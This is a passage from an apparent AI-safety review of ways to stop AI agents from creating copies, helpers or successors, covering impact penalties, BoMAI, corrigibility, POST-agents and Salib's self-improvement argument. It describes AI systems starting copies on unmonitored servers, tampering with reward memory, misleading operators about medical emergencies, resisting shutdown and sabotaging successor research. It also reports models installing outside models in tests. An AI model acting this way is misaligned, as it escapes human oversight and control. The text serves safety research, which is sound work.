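In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) avoid part of this problem by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a safe default. They used this method to restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on software repairs. One of the overseers could score how likely an action is to start another agent, which would need only a rough judgement and no definition of a descendant.

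Their method also adjusts λ automatically, changing it after each action by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed harm, α is the tolerated average and η sets how fast λ adjusts. If η is 0.5 and α is 0.01, a harmful action with ℓ = 1 raises λ by 0.495 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average of observed harm does not exceed α, even if the agent's situations are chosen to be as difficult as possible.

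This guarantee is useful for mistakes that people can tolerate occasionally, but if the harm is starting a descendant, an α of 0.01 allows one descendant for every hundred actions. The adjustment also depends on somebody noticing the harm. If an agent started a copy on an unmonitored server, the method would record a harmless action and lower λ.

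## Removing the motive or the means to create other agents

An AI penalized for its impact may still have a reason to create helpers, and Armstrong's examples all involve helpers that the penalty doesn't cover. In a comment on Armstrong's 2016 note, Alex Mennen instead suggested leaving the AI no reason to create them.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues against relying on penalties in an AI's goals to stop it from deceiving its programmers, blocking its off switch or building new agents without off switches. An AI that still has a reason to do these things will search for ways to do them that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. The paper considers any code that runs such a search dangerous, even if nobody expects the search to succeed. It compares the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooler to counteract the heater, when the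 designer should change the heater itself.

### An agent that gains nothing once the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who studied computer viruses.) BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining steps get a reward of 0.

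Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI usually earns a reward of 0.6 per step. After 40 steps, it could persuade the operator to leave the room and start a copy of it on a server. Leaving would end the episode, so BoMAI would keep the 24 it had earned and give up the other 36. The copy might become very powerful, but it could not add to the reward for the finished episode. Omohundro's argument that copies are useful for almost any goal therefore does not apply to copies outside the room.

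But BoMAI also has no incentive to avoid creating helper agents. If the operator later runs a program from BoMAI's last message, what the program does has no effect on BoMAI's reward. If the operator asks for software and gives the highest reward for a program that is itself a capable AI, BoMAI will write that program. Orseau's slot-centred agents are similarly indifferent to copies, and a small reward is enough to make them copy themselves.

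### What BoMAI has to believe

BoMAI learns how the world works from experience, so it must also learn that outside helpers are useless. Suppose the computer stores each reward in a memory cell. In one model of the world, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in another it is whatever number the cell contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit all the evidence. An agent that used the second model might trick the operator into starting an outside helper after leaving the room, such as a process that changes the cell, even though the design is supposed to make such helpers pointless.

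Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models that need a lot of memory. Each model is a program that can use only ℓ memory cells to predict what happens during an episode, though it has unlimited memory between episodes. Its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world changes during the episode and affects the reward should need extra cells to track those changes. If β is 0.5 and the model needs 20 extra cells, it starts with about a millionth of the weight of an otherwise similar model. Evidence that fits both models equally well leaves this ratio unchanged, and BoMAI plans with the single most probable model.

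Call a model benign if the rewards in an episode do not depend on anything BoMAI causes outside the room during that episode. The safety theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. It relies on these assumptions:

- The true world is among the models BoMAI considers. This requires an enormous set of models, such as all computable ones, so no real computer could run the algorithm.
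- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

As evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues compared neural networks that other people had trained on ten simulated control tasks. The network for the smallest task, whose state consists of 2 numbers, had layers up to 20 units wide. For two tasks with 24 numbers, the widths were 400 and 1,600. The comparison is rough, because widths differed fourfold between two tasks of the same size, and they offer it only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

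They also propose a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, with a metal cage to block radio signals. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They think a country or a large company could afford it.

The theorem puts no limit on how long BoMAI takes to become safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward, and to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but a strict ban must hold from the first episode.

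BoMAI never experiments by itself, unlike learning agents that sometimes start a copy just to see what happens. Instead, a human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and the probability of such an episode falls to zero as BoMAI learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), an online discussion of an earlier version, Cohen explained that an AI with enough curiosity might kill everyone to check whether doing so was "a weird cheat code".

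### What the short horizon costs

BoMAI's reward depends on what the operator thinks before leaving the room, so it is rewarded for convincing answers whether or not they are correct. In the online discussion, Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the right answer is yes, BoMAI would earn more reward by answering no, because a yes would make the operator leave and the rewards would stop. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can judge without leaving the room.

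Paul Christiano objected that anyone who relied on such answers would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen replied that once an AI has no goals outside the room, people can safely experiment with the setup until its answers improve. For example, a team could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own previous proposal, to get better at judging the next one. This reply depends on the room working as intended, and it does not apply to jobs that take place outside the room, such as running a data centre.

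A short horizon without a sealed room would not remove the motive. Suppose the chess AI, which earns 0.5 per step alone and 0.7 with a helper program, has to spend one step earning nothing to start the helper. Over four steps, starting the helper earns 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and playing alone earns 4 × 0.5 = 2, so an AI that cares about only the next four steps will start it. The horizon has to end before any helper can make up for the reward lost in starting it, and software helpers can do that very quickly.

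### Restricting outputs and access to weights

Limiting an AI to a specific set of outputs, as Armstrong suggests, removes its means of creating a helper, whatever its goals. A railway AI that can only set each signal to red or green cannot write a program unless somebody treats the signals as code. The restriction barely reduces the AI's usefulness here because the job requires no other outputs.

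The set of possible outputs must also be small. BoMAI's set of possible messages is fixed and finite because each message has a maximum length, but it can still be enormous. If a message can contain 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, and many of them are working programs. A Python program can print its own text in only 40 characters. Even a million yes-or-no answers can encode a 125-kilobyte program if someone records them. To set a strict limit, a designer would have to restrict the total information the AI could send, which would rule out writing software, reports and most other work people want from a language model.

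Denying an AI access to its own weights reduces its usefulness much less. A customer who uses a model through a company's servers does not need the model to read its own weight file. The main loss is in research, where an AI might help its developers find faults in its own network.

This restriction makes exact copying much harder but does little to stop an AI from setting up other helpers, such as the open model that Claude Opus 4.6 installed in tests by Air and colleagues. An AI could also train a new model on its own outputs, as in Hintze's experiments.

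### Weights that work on only one machine

Hardware could make exact copying harder still, even for someone who had the weights. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) calls ordinary digital models immortal because the same model can run on physically different machines. A low-power analog computer could learn to use the quirks of its own circuits. What it learned would be useful only on that machine and would disappear when the machine broke, so Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal.

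*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) formally defines a computation as immortal if it consists of steps from some fixed set of reference computations, combined in some order, and as mortal otherwise. For ordinary software, the reference set is a chip's instruction set, so the same program can run on every chip of that type.

For example, suppose a circuit should turn an input of 2 into an output of 6. A quirk of machine A multiplies the signal by 1.5, so training settles on a weight of 2 (2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6). If someone copies this weight to machine B, whose quirk multiplies the signal by 0.8, the output is 3.2. *Cognitive Silicon* (2025) argues that perfect cloning becomes impossible when a system's knowledge depends partly on its unique physical body.

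That is too strong for this example, because anyone who measured both machines could work out that B needs a weight of 3.75. A real machine would have a great many quirks, and Hinton's proposal needs a learning method that works without a good model of them. But the AI, or someone helping it, might later build such a model. Kleiner suggests that a mortal computation may be either an ordinary computation that an outside programmer does not fully know, or one that uses physical properties no ordinary program has. In the first case, the barrier lasts only until the programmer learns the missing details. In the second, it might be permanent, although Kleiner leaves open whether an ordinary computer could still carry out a mortal computation some other way.

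Switching from digital to analog hardware would give up very large advantages. Thousands of identical digital agents can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that every agent benefits from what the others learned. Hinton says this is why models such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Analog machines with different physical quirks could not share weights this way. Digital computers can also use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which Hinton says scales much better than any method found for analog hardware. *Mortal Computation* (2023) presents a more optimistic view, that general AI may need mortal computation, but this is a conjecture about future machines.

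A mortal AI could still have successors. Hinton describes a younger analog computer learning to mimic the outputs of an older one, and calls this education "a slow and painful process". The AI could also write ordinary digital programs to help it, since the restriction applies only to its own knowledge. It might also have a stronger motive to resist shutdown, because its machine would always hold its only copy. In the experiment that Arbel and colleagues cite, some models resisted more often when told that the machine held their only copy.

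### Successors that also accept shutdown

A designer who cannot prevent descendants can at least try to ensure that people can switch those descendants off. Soares and colleagues list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Nayebi (2026) still uses these requirements to define corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction by people.

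Soares and colleagues show that a natural way to meet the other requirements fails on successors. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility function and U_S one that rewards a complete shutdown. The agent chooses an action a, finds out whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. If nobody presses it, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E(U_N | not pressed; a) − E(U_S | pressed; a).

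The correction makes the two cases equally good in expectation, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. Adding a stop function would take a little time and reduce U_N from 100 to 99.9. If someone pressed the button, U_S would be 100 with the stop function and 0 without it.

| Software | Utility if nobody presses | Correction | Utility if somebody presses |
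|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 99.9 | 99.9 − 100 = −0.1 | 100 − 0.1 = 99.9 |
| Without one | 100 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

The agent leaves the stop function out of its subagents. The correction fully offsets the utility the agent loses when shutdown fails, so it will not give up any utility to make its subagents obey the button.

The method can give the agent a new reason to build machines. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so expected U_N given no press is 10. The correction raises the utility of the pressed case to 10 too, so the agent builds the arm to raise its expected utility from 5 to 10.

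Soares and colleagues also see a conflict between making successors obey and pursuing the normal goal, because nobody has specified how much of the goal the agent should sacrifice to ensure obedience. If it should sacrifice as much as necessary, the agent might use huge resources to check repeatedly that it could shut down. A strict ban on descendants has the same problem, since an AI that had to avoid them no matter what it sacrificed might never stop checking whether it had created one by accident.

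### POST-agents and their copies

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different way to keep an AI from resisting shutdown. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences only between same-length trajectories. More exactly:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
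2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley says an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. To train an agent to choose at random between trajectories of different lengths, he proposes lowering its reward when it repeatedly picks trajectories of the same length. He and his colleagues have made the method work in simple agents.

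With some further conditions, a POST-agent will never give anything up just to change when it shuts down. If one action gives a better result than another no matter how long the agent runs, the agent takes the better action, even if the other would probably keep it running for longer.

Suppose an agent that values paperclips can work alone, build a guard to keep people from its off switch, or start a copy of itself to make more paperclips.

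| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 2 | 6 | 10% | 2.4 |
| Build a guard | 1 | 5 | 90% | 4.6 |
| Start a copy | 3 | 10 | 10% | 3.7 |

An ordinary maximiser builds the guard, but a POST-agent does not, because building it leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. The POST-agent still starts the copy, which increases paperclip production in both cases. The design removes survival as a motive for making helpers, but the agent still has a reason to make useful ones. If it also values paperclips made after its own shutdown, it has even more reason to start a copy that keeps working.

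Thornley replies to the worry about subagents that exact copies are easy to make but have the same parameters as the original, so they will not give anything up to avoid shutdown either. An altered agent that lacked this trait but kept the original's abilities would probably require a new training process. The original would then have to make sure that the new agent shared its goals, which is hard, and people could watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance. Thornley accepts that it is difficult to ensure that agents always prefer subagents that people can shut down. But he expects people to notice a POST-agent's subagents, because the agent will not give anything up to hide them in order to delay shutdown.

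This argument favours allowing exact copies and forbidding altered ones, the opposite of a rule that bans only exact copies. The argument is reasonable as long as the original has the right property. If training failed to produce that property, every copy would inherit the failure.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the alternative to an exact copy is a newly trained agent. Opus 4.6 installed a model that somebody else had already trained, and doing so would not have passed on any special attitude to shutdown. A POST-agent might do the same if the other model were cheaper or better at the job. Denying an AI its own weights makes this more likely, because it rules out exact copies, the only helpers certain to inherit the property. A designer who relies on inheritance may therefore have to give the AI a controlled way to start copies of itself and block it from installing other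 models.

### Would an AI fear its own successor?

Perhaps an AI would avoid creating powerful successors without any special design. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, applies the usual argument that advanced AI endangers people to an AI that could build a better one:

1. An AI of any level of ability can have almost any goal, so an improved AI might not share its maker's goal.
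2. Resources and self-preservation help with most goals, so an improved AI with a different goal may take resources from its maker or destroy it.
3. Giving an improved AI the right goal is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
4. An AI will probably understand this danger before it can solve the problem of giving a successor the right goal.
5. AIs that want to avoid self-improvement can cooperate to prevent it.

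Salib concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume, even if it becomes technically possible.

Salib defends the third premise by arguing that an AI's learned goals may differ from its objective function, the formula that scored its performance in training. An AI could give its successor the same objective function, but the successor might not learn the same goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. There were always more chests than keys in training, so it learned to collect every key. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

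An AI that researchers rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor in the same way, the successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips but would be a failure by the first AI's standards. The first AI could not just copy its own goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

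### Exact copies and solved alignment

This difficulty disappears if the AI makes exact copies, because they have the same learned goals and need no further training. Salib gives two reasons why the AI might still hesitate. First, large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members want. Second, the AI's goal may refer to the AI itself. If it wants to maximise the metal that it bends, a copy will want to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and the two will compete. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common, because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself.

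The second reason depends on how the AI is trained. A developer who trains an AI to direct a team of subagents will probably reward it for the team's results, and that reward gives the AI no reason to insist on doing the work itself. Even an AI with a self-referential goal could use a copy that was easy to control, or a helper too weak to threaten it. Salib's argument is mainly about successors more capable than their maker, so it offers little reassurance about a thousand copies or a swarm of simpler agents.

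An AI that has solved alignment, the problem of giving another AI the intended goals, has no reason to fear a successor. Salib considers the order in which an AI might become able to improve itself, recognise the danger of doing so and align an improved version.

| Order of abilities | Result |
|---|---|
| Danger first, then the other two in either order | No self-improvement until the AI has solved alignment |
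| Improvement, danger, alignment | Some self-improvement, then a pause until the AI has solved alignment |
| Improvement, alignment, danger | Self-improvement without a pause |
| Alignment first, then the other two in either order | Self-improvement as soon as the AI is able |

Salib thinks AIs will probably learn to recognize the danger of improved AIs first, then to build them, and then to align them, because each ability seems to require more than the one before. In 2024, GPT-4 could explain the danger but did not seem very good at AI research, and nobody had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the choice were up to the AIs. AIs would learn to solve alignment early only if it were easier than expected, and then people would probably solve it soon too.

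This reply is fair about the overall danger, but it doesn't hold for a ban on creating successors. In every row of the table, the AI is reluctant to build successors only until it can align them. Research that makes successors more trustworthy would also remove this reason not to build them, much as tiling makes an agent's copies more attractive to it.

Current systems show little reluctance to create successors. The coding agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote improved versions of themselves whenever the controlling program prompted them to. This may be a weak test of reluctance, because their underlying language model never changed, but the experiment gives no evidence of a natural barrier to creating successors.

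If Salib's fifth premise is true, reluctant AIs could also be dangerous. AIs might coordinate better than people by showing each other their code, or by predicting each other's choices if they are identical. They might then also try to stop people from building better AIs, by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. They would have an additional motive to do so, since people usually stop running old models once they have better ones. Salib presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from superintelligence, but it would also mean that an AI with a strong aversion to successors might sabotage its developers' work on the next model. Designers would have to limit the aversion to successors that the AI itself creates, which again requires a rule for deciding who created a successor.
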